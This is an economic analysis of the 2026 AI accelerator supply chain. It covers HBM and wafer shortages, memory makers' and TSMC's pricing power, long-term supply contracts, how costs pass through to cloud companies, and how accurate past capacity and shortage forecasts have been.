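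On-chip memory goes furthest in avoiding DRAM. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip, which came from its $20 billion purchase of Groq, runs the decode phase from about 500 MB of very fast memory called SRAM. Chipmakers produce SRAM in logic processes, so it needs no DRAM wafers. But the 160 GB model in the earlier example would need 320 of these chips for its parameters alone, so Nvidia pairs them with Rubin GPUs, whose HBM provides the capacity. Heavy use of on-chip memory would also move demand from memory makers to foundries, which are short of advanced wafers too.

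## How does a shortage turn into pricing power?

Sellers can charge more in a shortage when they cannot make more of a part and buyers lose more by going without it than by paying extra. Both conditions hold for AI chips. New fabs and packaging plants take years to build, so output is nearly fixed for the next few quarters, and an accelerator missing one part brings in no revenue.

A rough calculation shows that a cloud company loses far more by going without memory than by paying double for it. At $4 an hour, the median rent of an H200 at the end of 2025, an accelerator that customers rent 70% of the time brings in about $24,500 a year before running costs. TrendForce puts the average price of HBM in 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit, or an eighth of a gigabyte (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). At that price, the 288 GB in a B300 or a Rubin costs about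 $3,850. A company that paid double would earn back the extra $3,850 in about eight weeks, while one that refused would lose the whole year's rent.

### Scarcity profit and monopoly profit

In the invented month from the first section, four equal firms make enough HBM for 200,000 accelerators. Suppose the HBM for one accelerator costs them $2,000 to make, and that buyers respond to its price like this:

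| Price of HBM per accelerator | Accelerators buyers want | Sellers' total profit at that volume |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 300,000 | $0.6 billion |
| $8,000 | 250,000 | $1.5 billion |
| $12,000 | 200,000 | $2.0 billion |
| $16,000 | 150,000 | $2.1 billion |
| $20,000 | 100,000 | $1.8 billion |

If the four firms compete and run their lines at full capacity, the price settles at $12,000, where buyers demand exactly as many units as the firms can make. The $10,000 above cost is scarcity profit, which the firms earn without withholding output.

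A single owner of all the lines would earn $0.1 billion more by idling a quarter of them and charging $16,000. The extra is monopoly profit, which comes from deliberately making less. If only one of the four competing firms cut its output by a quarter, the price would rise by just $1,000 and the firm's profit would fall from $500 million to about $413 million.

If new lines raised capacity to 300,000 accelerators, competition would push the price down to $4,000 and eliminate most of the profit, but the single owner would leave those lines idle and keep charging $16,000.

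Memory makers in 2026 look like competing firms rather than firms holding back supply to keep prices up, at least in how they run their existing lines. SK hynix said customers wanted twice as much HBM as it could deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). It planned to run its newest fab, M15X, at full capacity by the end of the year to make more HBM4. It also expected to sell about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026).

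Investment is harder to judge because a company's accounts don't show why it builds slowly. SK hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026 and to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Much of the shareholder money came from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, a Japanese memory company, but SK hynix could still have paid for more fabs than it was building. Slow cleanroom construction and fear of another glut probably explain some of the gap. But each memory maker also knows that a new fab lowers the price of everything it already sells. If that slows investment, part of the profit is closer to monopoly profit, even though the companies never agreed on anything.

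### How a part's price reaches the accelerator

The effect of a price rise on the cost of an accelerator depends on how much of that cost the part makes up. If designers go on buying the same quantities,

percentage rise in product cost = part's cost share × percentage rise in part's price.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025. The wafer and packaging increases below are the top of the ranges that TSMC was reportedly considering for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC has not confirmed them. The HBM increase is TrendForce's September forecast for the average price in 2027, as reported by UDN.

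| Component | Spending in 2025 | Cost share | Price rise | Rise in accelerator cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | $7.0 billion | 13% | 10% | 1.3% |
| CoWoS packaging | $8.3 billion | 16% | 20% | 3.2% |
| HBM | $31.5 billion | 60% | 121% | 73% |
| Substrates, boards and assembly | $5.3 billion | 10% | | |

Together, the three increases would raise the cost of the same chips from $52.1 billion to $92.6 billion. HBM would account for 94% of the added cost, and its share of the total would rise to 75%.

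The 2025 shares are approximate. Epoch AI puts memory's share at 63% for the last quarter of 2025. The share could be as low as 54% if memory cost the least that Epoch AI thinks plausible and every other component cost the most, or as high as 73% in the reverse case. Across that range, a 121% rise in memory's cost would add between 65% and 88% to the total cost. Packaging's share is also uncertain. If a CoWoS wafer cost an average of $10,000, as TrendForce reported, packaging's share would be about 11% and HBM's about 64%.

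HBM price forecasts changed considerably in less than a year. In December 2025, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast that HBM3E prices would fall in 2026, though by less than it had previously expected. In July 2026, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who thought HBM prices could more than double in 2027. In August, TrendForce reported two lower forecasts for 2027: unnamed analysts expected a rise of over 50%, and the bank UBS expected 79%. By the cost-share rule, those rises would add 30% and 48% to the cost of an accelerator. In November, TrendForce forecast a 121.6% rise, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, which matches the September forecast.

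Some of this rise comes from designers buying a newer product. Sean reports that HBM4 will make up 51% of shipments in 2027, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. Samsung reportedly asked for a price in the mid-to-upper $4 range, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). If HBM4 averages $4.50, the other 49% must average about $2.87 for the overall average to be $3.70. Samsung's HBM3E sold for about $1.50 in 2026, so older memory would also get much more expensive, although the other 49% includes some HBM4E, which costs more than HBM3E.

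Designers can also buy less memory, which the rule doesn't account for. UDN reports that stacks with eight DRAM dies will probably cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit than stacks with twelve, because fewer dies share the cost of the base die. Cutting an accelerator from 384 GB to 256 GB this way would remove a third of its memory but reduce its memory bill by only 20% to 27%.

### Which chokepoints threaten through price?

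Akimitsu concludes that a chokepoint is dangerous because buyers may lose the part, not because its price may rise. The evidence comes from minerals such as gallium. Under the cost-share rule, the price rise can be the danger instead when an input makes up most of a product's cost.

T-glass and Ajinomoto's insulating film are good examples of inputs that add little to an accelerator's cost but are needed to build it. Suppose, as a guess, that $10 of an accelerator's $7,000 in components is T-glass. If Nittobo charged ten times as much for the glass, the components would cost $90 more, an increase of 1.3%. If Nittobo stopped deliveries, nobody could finish the substrate.

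At TrendForce's 2027 average price, 288 GB of HBM would cost about $8,500, some $4,700 more than in 2026. HBM also limits how many accelerators the industry can make, so buyers face risks to both price and supply. Processor wafers and packaging have a smaller effect. Doubling the price of either would add 13% to 16% to the cost of an accelerator, which designers would notice but could bear.

### Why concentration does not prove pricing power

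Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

index = sum of the squares of each seller's market share, in per cent.

One seller with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal sellers give 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would be just as concentrated. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each layer of the AI industry:

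| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| CoWoS packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium (by country) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration does not determine pricing power. HBM prices are rising faster than packaging prices, even though packaging is more concentrated. HBM also became less concentrated as the shortage grew worse. Its concentration index, calculated from the Counterpoint market shares in the first section, fell from about 4,760 in the second quarter of 2025 to about 3,910 a year later. SK hynix lost 14 points of market share over that year but became far more profitable.

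Akimitsu acknowledges the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that a high market share may simply show that an efficient company has won customers. Akimitsu replies that the markets in the paper are narrow steps with no ready substitutes, so a high index does mark a real bottleneck. This is a good reason to call packaging a chokepoint, but it does not show what a seller can charge.

The index leaves out spare capacity. The three HBM makers would undercut one another if they had idle lines, but they have no reason to when their lines are full. The index also leaves out how concentrated the buyers are. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 69% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, Google 8%, AMD 7% and Amazon 6%. The same index calculated for buyers would be at least 4,900, higher than for sellers. Nvidia could push prices down as long as it could threaten to move its orders to another memory maker.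 It lost most of that bargaining power once none of the three had memory to spare.

### Who earned how much

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, including wear on machines, but before interest and tax.

| Company | Period | Operating margin | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Third quarter of 2026 | 80% | 47% |
| Samsung, chip division | Third quarter of 2026 | 72% | |
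| Samsung, whole company | Third quarter of 2026 | 55% | 14% |
| TSMC | Third quarter of 2026 | 59% | 51% |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2025 | 62% | 54% |

Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion won (Mathur, 2026, *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*). Its memory revenue was 140.7 trillion won, up 427% in a year (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*). The TSMC figures come from *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (The Tribune, 2026). Nvidia's come from its accounts for a year that ended before memory prices rose sharply, so they show its profitability before the memory shortage, not since.

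SK hynix's accounts show how much of its gain came from higher prices. Its quarterly revenue rose about 80 trillion won in a year, while its operating costs rose only 8 trillion. If unit costs had stayed the same, prices would have had to rise to about 2.6 times their earlier level to lift its margin from 47% to 80%. According to Hardwareluxx, its average DRAM price rose by a high-twenties percentage in the third quarter alone and its total revenue rose 32%, so higher prices account for most of that quarter's growth.

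For TSMC, the same calculation gives a price rise of only about 20%. That probably overstates the rise for the same wafer, because margins also improve when fabs run fuller and customers buy more advanced products. TSMC's gross margin, which excludes costs such as research and administration, rose 6.9 percentage points in a year to 66.4% but fell 1.3 points from the previous quarter as N2 shipments grew, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). SK hynix's operating profit was about $62 billion, more than double TSMC's $27.4 billion.

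### Why does TSMC charge less than it could?

TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and a price rise would barely affect its customers. The price of processor wafers would have to rise by about 545% to add as much to the cost of an accelerator as HBM is forecast to add. IFP found that some customers have reportedly offered to pay double the price. TSMC was considering an increase of 5% to 10%.

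One possible reason TSMC limits its price increases is fear of losing orders to rivals. Suppose a customer buys $10 billion of wafers a year and TSMC charges it 30% more for two years, bringing in an extra $6 billion. At a gross margin of 66%, TSMC makes $6.6 billion a year in gross profit from that customer at normal prices. If the surcharge led the customer to move more than about 9% of its orders to Samsung or Intel for the next ten years, TSMC would be worse off. This assumes TSMC could not replace the lost orders. It could have done so easily in 2026, but might not be able to in 2031, when rival fabs may be better.

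This can't be the whole explanation, since Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have closer rivals than TSMC and raised their prices much more. The difference is probably that a chip designer spends years fitting a design to TSMC's process and cannot quickly take it elsewhere. If TSMC used that dependence to charge as much as possible, designers would think harder before committing their next chip. By charging less than it could, TSMC protects a reputation that brings in orders for years.

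Ordinary DRAM is a standard product, and a PC maker can switch from Micron to Samsung with relatively little work. So a memory maker that kept its prices low in a shortage would have no reason to expect customers to stay loyal when prices fell. Memory makers also have to earn enough in good years to cover bad ones such as 2023.

HBM lies between the two. It needs Nvidia's approval and sells under yearly contracts, as wafers do, but it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers. That competition gave memory makers much of their bargaining power. According to S&P Global (2026), analysts in January 2026 expected average prices for ordinary DRAM to rise that year by 116% at Samsung, 78% at SK hynix and 54% at Micron, and HBM prices to rise much less. They expected Samsung's ordinary DRAM to sell for 79 cents per gigabit. Since one gigabit of HBM takes the wafer area of at least three gigabits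 of ordinary DRAM, Samsung would have needed about $2.37 per gigabit of HBM to earn the same from a wafer. The average HBM price in 2026 was $1.67. Much of the rise expected in 2027 therefore looks like HBM prices catching up with what the same wafers could already earn as ordinary DRAM.

When a seller keeps its price below what buyers would pay, it has to ration the product by something other than price. TSMC gives priority to large customers with a long record of steady orders. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, July 2026) describes chip designers who had orders from their own customers but could not get supply. Under this kind of rationing, the profit from scarcity goes to the customers who get supply. If Nvidia pays $20,000 for a wafer that another designer would buy for $40,000, TSMC has in effect given Nvidia $20,000.

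TSMC seems to be mixing the two methods. According to Tom's Hardware, customers who want more than their original allocation in 2027 may have to pay premiums that raise some costs by as much as 25%. Regular customers would then keep a moderate price for most of their wafers, and TSMC would earn more on the additional ones. Some customers reportedly offered 100% extra, so a 25% increase would still leave a queue.

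TSMC's price lists are secret, so none of this evidence comes from them. Reputation and long relationships are a stronger explanation than fear of rivals, mainly because they also explain why memory makers behaved differently.

### Long-term agreements

Buyers who fear being left out can reserve supply years ahead. SK hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers by October 2026, up from ten a quarter earlier. The contracts typically run for five years and cover more than half of its total capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung wants similar contracts for 60% to 70% of its capacity up to 2030, and all its HBM output for 2027 is already under contract, according to Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026). Samsung seems to have signed the 2027 contracts quickly, since in August TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described the talks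 for that year as stuck since the second quarter.

SK hynix also told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). The claim is weaker than it sounds because it includes volumes that customers were still discussing as well as those they had signed for. These talks may reflect real purchasing plans, as SK hynix argued, but customers can still leave a negotiation.

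SK hynix's agreements let the price follow the market within an agreed range. In April, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that cloud companies had signed contracts with a minimum price. Suppose a contract sets a range of $20 to $35 per gigabyte:

| Market price | Price the customer pays | Who gains, per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | Supplier, $10 |
| $30 | $30 | Neither |
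| $50 | $35 | Customer, $15 |

The minimum price protects the supplier against a glut, which makes it safer to build a fab. The maximum price protects the customer if the shortage gets worse. SK hynix has not published its range, so outsiders can't tell which side got the better deal. A supplier negotiating during a shortage could probably insist on a high minimum. But if a glut left customers paying twice the market price, they would press hard to renegotiate, and the minimum would protect the supplier only if it was willing to enforce it.

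Long-term agreements shift supply risk onto buyers without one. If contracts cover 50 of every 100 wafers and a production problem cuts output to 90, contract customers still get their 50, while other buyers get 40 instead of 50, a 20% drop. If contracts cover 65 wafers, the other buyers' supply falls from 35 to 25, or 29%. This gives smaller companies a reason to sign too. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking agreements with Samsung and SK hynix, some running to 2035.

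### Prepayment and customer-funded plants

A customer can go further and pay before the supplier delivers anything. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion, earns $15 billion above that cost if demand arrives, and is worthless if it does not. Building pays on average only if the chance of demand is above

20 ÷ (20 + 15) ≈ 57%.

If a customer makes a nonrefundable $8 billion payment towards its future purchases, the supplier can lose only $12 billion, and the threshold falls to 12 ÷ (12 + 15) ≈ 44%. A supplier that put the odds at 50% would therefore build only with the prepayment.

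A prepayment gives the supplier a cheap loan and a customer with a strong reason to keep buying. The customer gets a reserved place in the queue and output that would otherwise not exist, but it risks not needing the parts, or the supplier running into trouble before delivering them. Other buyers gain if the money pays for a plant that the supplier would not have built, because the new plant leaves existing capacity free for them. If the supplier would have built the plant anyway, they lose out, because the prepayment just moves the paying customer to the front of the queue.

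Customer funding matters most to small suppliers. Nvidia's payment to Ibiden for substrates probably changed what Ibiden was willing to build. Customers' offers to fund SK hynix's expansion, which Epoch AI reported, matter less because the company could pay for its own machines. By the end of September 2026 it held 98.7 trillion won (about $74 billion) more in cash than it owed. The offers give SK hynix a commitment that somebody will buy the output, but a long-term agreement with a minimum price does much the same without giving a customer a claim on the plant.

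### Who ends up paying?

The cost of a part matters less to buyers further down the chain because the part makes up a smaller share of what they buy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* makes clear that its $52.1 billion figure covers only accelerators, not servers, networking or buildings. The figure also excludes the chip designer's profit.

That profit is large. Fubon expects Nvidia to sell 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026. If Nvidia sold a quarter of them in the quarter to October, its $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue came to about $52,000 per GPU, including the processors and networking equipment it sells alongside them. If it sold 2.5 million, the figure would be nearer $43,000. At $52,000 per GPU, HBM that costs $3,850 makes up about 7% of what the customer pays, compared with 60% of the component cost. A 121% rise in the HBM price would add about 9% to the customer's bill. Akimitsu's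 claim therefore holds better for a cloud company buying from Nvidia than for Nvidia buying from SK hynix.

Nvidia seems to plan to pass the increase on to its customers. In August, TrendForce cited a Bloomberg report that Nvidia would raise prices for its Rubin and Blackwell servers by more than 15% in early 2027. A 15% rise on revenue of $43,000 to $52,000 per GPU is about $6,500 to $7,900, which more than covers the $4,700 rise in the average cost of 288 GB of HBM. If Rubin's HBM4 cost $4.50 per gigabit, the increase over the 2026 average would be about $6,500, which the 15% rise would still just cover. Nvidia also has to pay more for the ordinary DRAM in its servers, which may reduce what it has left over.

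Nvidia's percentage margin could still fall. For example, a GPU that sells for $50,000 and contains $7,000 of components leaves $43,000, or 86% of the price, to cover everything else, including profit. If components rise by $4,700 and the price rises by 15% to $57,500, the GPU leaves $45,800, but that is only 80% of the new price. Investors who watch percentages would see a lower margin, though Nvidia would earn more dollars on each GPU.

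Nvidia's ability to pass costs on also strengthens its suppliers, who risk little by asking for more once Nvidia has shown that its customers will pay. TrendForce noted that the planned increase could help memory makers argue for higher HBM prices in their talks with Nvidia.

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, so they do not pay Nvidia's profit. Components therefore make up a much larger share of their cost per chip than they do for Nvidia's customers, and a 73% rise in component cost feeds almost directly into that cost. Their chips probably remain cheaper than Nvidia's, but the percentage gap narrows.

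Cloud companies bear the increase first, through higher capital spending. Microsoft's plan to spend $190 billion in a year includes about $25 billion for higher component prices, and Meta raised its 2026 budget by $10 billion for the same reason, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026). Microsoft is paying about 15% more than the roughly $165 billion the same equipment would have cost without the price rises.

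The rise in GPU rents during 2026 suggests that cloud companies could recover much of this from their customers. But it does not show that they were passing on costs in the usual sense, because they bought most of their H100s in 2023 and 2024, long before memory prices rose, and still charged more for them in 2026. They are earning their own scarcity profit on those older chips, which helps pay for the more expensive new ones. If customers stopped competing for computing power, rents would fall regardless of what the new chips had cost, and cloud companies would have to absorb the difference.

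Phone and PC makers have the least room to pass costs on, because buyers can keep an old device for another year. Ganglani reported that the memory shortage had cut into electronics makers' margins. Samsung makes both phones and memory chips. In the third quarter of 2026, its mobile and networks business lost 0.6 trillion won despite higher revenue, partly because of memory costs, while its chip division made 106.5 trillion won.

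## How far ahead can component supply be forecast?

Most leading-edge wafers and memory chips made in 2028 will come from plants begun by the end of 2026. TSMC's C. C. Wei said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. A fab approved in December 2026 would therefore open between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029, and reach full production between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

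TSMC plans on the same timetable. According to an automated summary by the software company VectorShift (2026) of TSMC's January call, the money it spends now will add volume in 2028 and 2029, while growth in 2026 and 2027 depends on getting more out of existing plants. TSMC invested $101 billion from 2023 to 2025, and its budget for 2026 alone is about 60% of that.

Other ways of adding output are faster, so supply is much less fixed in some parts of the chain than in others. The table shows the latest date a company could have decided to expand and still added output by mid-2028, based on the lead times given earlier for tools, packaging and substrates.

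| Way to add output | Time from decision to first output | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|
| New wafer fab | 2 to 3 years | Between mid-2025 and mid-2026 |
| New substrate plant | 34 months, as at Ibiden's Ono plant | August 2025 |
| Extra wafer tools in a finished cleanroom | Up to 8 months, plus installation | Autumn 2027 |
| Extra packaging tools in an existing plant | 7 to 9 months, plus installation | Autumn 2027 |

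The deadline for deciding to build new fabs and substrate plants has passed. TSMC can still add packaging capacity in response to news that arrives in 2027 if it has floor space for the tools.

### What can still change

TSMC's sales forecasts show how much can change without a new fab. In April 2026 the company expected revenue to grow by more than 30% that year, in July by slightly more than 40%, and in October by 44%, as Focus Taiwan reported. Revenue is 11% higher with 44% growth than with 30%. Some of the difference comes from caution in the April forecast and some from price, but part of it is extra output. Besides converting 5-nanometre tools to N3, TSMC plans to close two old fabs and reuse their space for leading-edge work.

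Yield has a similar effect. If designers raised the yield of their large dies from 60% to 70%, the same wafers would give 17% more working dies. If AI chips take 60% of an N3 capacity of 165,000 wafers a month in 2026, they would use about 99,000, and the higher yield would be equivalent to another 16,500 wafers a month.

A correct forecast of total wafer output can still lead to a badly wrong forecast of accelerator supply, because wafers can move from one kind of customer to another. SemiAnalysis expected AI's share of TSMC's N3 wafers to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. Even if TSMC made no more N3 wafers in 2027 than in 2026, that rise would give AI designers 43% more of them.

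Delays have the opposite effect, though plants do not always run late. TSMC's second Arizona fab, for example, is due to start slightly ahead of its earlier schedule, according to 张. Delays caused by events outside the industry are harder to predict. In April, trouble in the Middle East threatened supplies of helium, hydrogen and the liquefied natural gas that Taiwan burns for electricity. TSMC had several suppliers and its own stocks of the industrial gases, but the government had announced secure fuel supplies only "through at least May", about six weeks ahead. TSMC's revenue for that quarter was at the top of its forecast, so any disruption was small.

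### How shortages lead to gluts

Because plants take years to build, chipmakers have to invest on the basis of orders that may not last. CNAS describes how this went wrong during and after the pandemic:

1. Early in 2020, carmakers and electronics companies expected a slump and cancelled chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers.
2. Demand recovered, and the carmakers could not get their place back. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars stood unfinished for want of chips that cost a few dollars, which cost the industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021.
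3. Customers who feared another shortage ordered the same chips twice.
4. Chipmakers expanded to meet these orders, overshot the real demand, and were left with idle capacity and heavy losses.
5. TSMC and the big memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, just as AI companies began to buy in quantity.

Double ordering is so damaging because it inflates the apparent shortfall by a much larger factor than it inflates apparent demand. Suppose customers need 120 chips and factories can make 100, a shortfall of 20. If every customer orders twice what it needs, chipmakers see orders for 240 and a shortfall of 140. Even if they cautiously build for only half of that shortfall, they add capacity for 70 more chips. If real demand has grown to 140 when the plants open, 30 of the 170 chips they could make have no buyer.

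Gluts have cut the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers to three main ones, which has probably changed its cycle of shortage and glut. If one company builds a plant that raises world output by 5%, and prices fall by 10%, a company that had 5% of the market would double its output and increase its revenue by 80%. A company that had a third of the market would sell 15% more, but its revenue would rise by less than 4%, which would hardly pay for the plant. Three large producers therefore have less reason than twenty small ones to overbuild or to end a shortage quickly. China's CXMT, with 9% of the DRAM market, would increase its revenue by about 40% by building the same plant. It has the most to gain from expanding and is the most likely to overbuild, if it can get the equipment.

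### How well earlier forecasts did

Forecasts for the next quarter are very accurate. In April 2026 TSMC forecast second-quarter revenue of $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion, and actual revenue was $40.2 billion. In July it forecast $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion for the third quarter, and actual revenue was $46.7 billion, 2% above the top of the range. This accuracy is expected because a leading-edge wafer spends three months or more in the fab, and most of the wafers were already in production when TSMC made the forecast.

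Packaging forecasts made in 2023 for the end of 2024 were much worse. In June 2023, TrendForce forecast that CoWoS capacity would reach 12,000 wafers a month by December and that advanced packaging would then grow by 30% to 40% in 2024 (TechPowerUp, 2023). Supply-chain reports in 3D InCites' *Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023) gave 14,500 to 16,600 for the end of 2024. JPMorgan's analysts were far more optimistic in August, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023). A September news report, reposted in the forum thread *AI GPU production to be constrained till end of 2024*, put the plan at around 20,000. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* gave another forecast in August 2024. The last column compares the midpoint of each forecast with the midpoint of Epoch AI's later estimate of what TSMC had built.

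| Date of forecast | Who made or reported it | CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2024 | Compared with later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | TrendForce, reported by TechPowerUp | 15,600–16,800 | 43% |
| July 2023 | Supply-chain reports, 3D InCites | 14,500–16,600 | 41% |
| August 2023 | JPMorgan, reported by TrendForce | 28,000–30,000 | 77% |
| September 2023 | Reposted news report | about 20,000 | 53% |
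| August 2024 | Epoch AI | 33,000–35,000 | 91% |
| Later estimate | Epoch AI | 35,000–40,000 | |

Most of the 2023 figures were reports of TSMC's plans at the time. The company publicly promised only to double capacity by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Preps More Advanced Tools For AMD’s MI300, Booming Sales Expected*. That would have meant 16,000 wafers a month, up from 8,000 in mid-2023. TSMC could order more tools as soon as demand rose, and it did, so the plan underestimated capacity 18 months later. Later forecasts were too high. One report expected 80,000 wafers a month in 2025, more than TSMC had by the end of that year.

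The score is uncertain because some of Epoch AI's year-end figures come from TrendForce, which also made the forecast. The gap between 16,000 and 37,500 is too big for this overlap to matter much.

### Forecasts of when a shortage ends

In July 2023, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis correctly identified packaging, not wafers, as the bottleneck for Nvidia's H100, and wrote that the chip would stay sold out until the first quarter of 2024. Three weeks later, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, expected the shortage to last through the second quarter of 2024. For packaging, at least, that end date was about nine months too early, because the four big designers were still using 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity until March 2025. Conditions eased sooner for H100 renters, since rents were already falling in late 2024.

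Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a better forecast. In September 2023 he told Nikkei Asia that the packaging shortage would take about 18 months to resolve, or until about March 2025. In the next quarter, the designers' use of capacity dropped to 83%. Liu knew what TSMC had ordered, but he may also have been lucky, because both demand and supply turned out to be much higher than anyone was planning for in 2023.

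Patel and colleagues also doubted Micron's promises to ship HBM3E in early 2024 and to win a larger share of HBM than it had of ordinary DRAM. Micron kept the first promise, announcing volume production in February 2024. It had not kept the second by mid-2026, when it had 18% of HBM revenue and about 21% of DRAM revenue.

The transcript of Wei's call with investors shows that he gave no date for when supply would meet demand. CNAS wrote that he had said supply would fall short until 2027, and that forecast has circulated since April 2026. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked when TSMC could meet demand, and Wei answered that fabs take two to three years to build and that he expected supply "to continue to be very tight". Hariharan concluded aloud that 2027 would be very tight too, and Wei did not contradict him. So when TSMC said in July that the gap was still very big, and in October that 2027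 would be tighter than 2026, its outlook had probably changed less than CNAS's account suggests.

Google's 2026 TPU shipments can soon be compared with the analysts' reduced forecast of three million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, which implies about 485,000 for the second. With the 441,000 that Google shipped in the first quarter, the nine-month total is about 1.73 million. Google would need almost 1.3 million in the fourth quarter to reach three million, another rise of about 60%. That is possible, particularly if its other partner, MediaTek, adds some, but the original forecast of four million can no longer be met.

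### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast extended much further, to 2030. Epoch expected production of AI processor dies to grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with packaging and HBM. It calculated that by 2030 one AI company could probably devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to a single training run, with a plausible range of 20 million to 400 million.

Most of that twentyfold range comes from compounding. Over six years, output grows 4.8-fold at 30% a year and 64-fold at 100%. An error of a few percentage points in the yearly rate changes the forecast little in the first year but much more by the sixth.

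So far growth has been close to the top of the range. CoWoS capacity rose by roughly 87% in 2025, and the HBM market almost doubled in dollars. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, faster than the number of dies because each new chip is also more powerful. Extrapolating 2023's roughly sixfold growth for two more years would have overestimated the computing power sold by a factor of almost six.

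The forecast was less accurate about which part would run short. Epoch AI thought electricity would limit AI first, and chips second because of packaging and memory. It did not expect wafers to be the main limit, since H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity in 2024, and it was right about wafers through 2025. Epoch AI considered it plausible that Nvidia would one day outbid Apple and take over a leading-edge node, but left this out of its main forecast. By 2026 AI designers together were taking most of N3. The total was easier to forecast than the bottleneck because companies rushed to add capacity wherever everyone could see a shortage.

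Further ahead, other factors may become the main limit on supply. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that the chips made by 2034 will provide more than 10^36 calculations in total, although they expect a large expansion.

### Shortage until 2030, or a glut before then?

The memory makers expect a long shortage. SK hynix warned in October 2026 that the shortage could last through 2030, according to Ganglani. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, says supply will fall substantially short of demand "for the foreseeable future", according to CNAS. Samsung warned in October that the shortage would get worse. Independent analysts at TrendForce expect no large addition to output before 2028.

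All three companies profit from predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one sign long contracts at high prices. The contracts are better evidence than the predictions. Customers have committed to more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and few would do that if they expected the same memory to be cheaper next year. This supports a forecast of shortage into 2028. The evidence for a shortage in 2030 is much weaker, since it consists mainly of the sellers' predictions and volumes that customers are still negotiating.

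Judging by its spending, SK hynix may be less sure of the shortage it predicts than it sounds. It raised investment from about 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion won in 2026, while its profits rose far faster. A fab begun in early 2027 would open in 2029 or early 2030, in time to profit from the last part of the predicted shortage. Slow cleanroom construction may partly explain the restraint.

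Wei was more careful in July. He expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was "not very sure" whether it would dip before then. A seller gains nothing by mentioning a dip, so his caveat deserves more weight than a plain promise of scarcity. In October he saw no sign of AI demand slowing, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026).

Investors were less confident. On 28 October SK hynix's shares stood just over 50% below their mid-year peak, even after rising 10.9% that day on record results. Ganglani attributes the fall, which hit AI-related shares in general, to slow data-centre construction and doubts about the returns on AI spending. SK hynix had just postponed the stock-market listing of its American unit Solidigm. *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Samsung's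 shares had dropped earlier in the month because investors had hoped for more than the rise of over 780% in quarterly profit that it forecast. It also quotes Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, as saying that chipmakers would feel it quickly if the biggest buyers slowed down, whether because of funding costs or because AI companies chose to develop new models more slowly.

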